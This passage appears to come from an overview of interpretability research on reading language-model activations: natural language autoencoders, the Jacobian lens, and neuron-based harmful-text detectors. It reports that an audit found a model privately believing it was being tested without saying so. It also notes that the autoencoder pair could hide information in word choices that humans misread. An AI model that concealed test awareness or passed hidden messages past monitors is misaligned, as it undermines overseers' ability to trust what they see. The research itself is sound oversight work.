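*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this reading.

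A paragraph can express things that a list of separate features can't, such as who is doing what to whom. But the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle pass information through odd word choices that a human reader would misunderstand. Running another language model to write the descriptions also uses up most of the compute that a probe saves, so this method is better suited to examining suspicious cases than to checking every token.

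The Jacobian lens is an alternative that requires less compute and reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version that needs only one matrix per layer.

Some researchers have gone back to individual neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a well-known image model. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are in a version with later design improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company behind Rakuten's SAE monitor, and calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

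Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in open models, using a method that needs no labelled examples or SAE. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap choose each neuron using its automated description, its strongest examples and a reading of its effect on the model's output, so an inaccurate description is less likely to decide the choice by itself.
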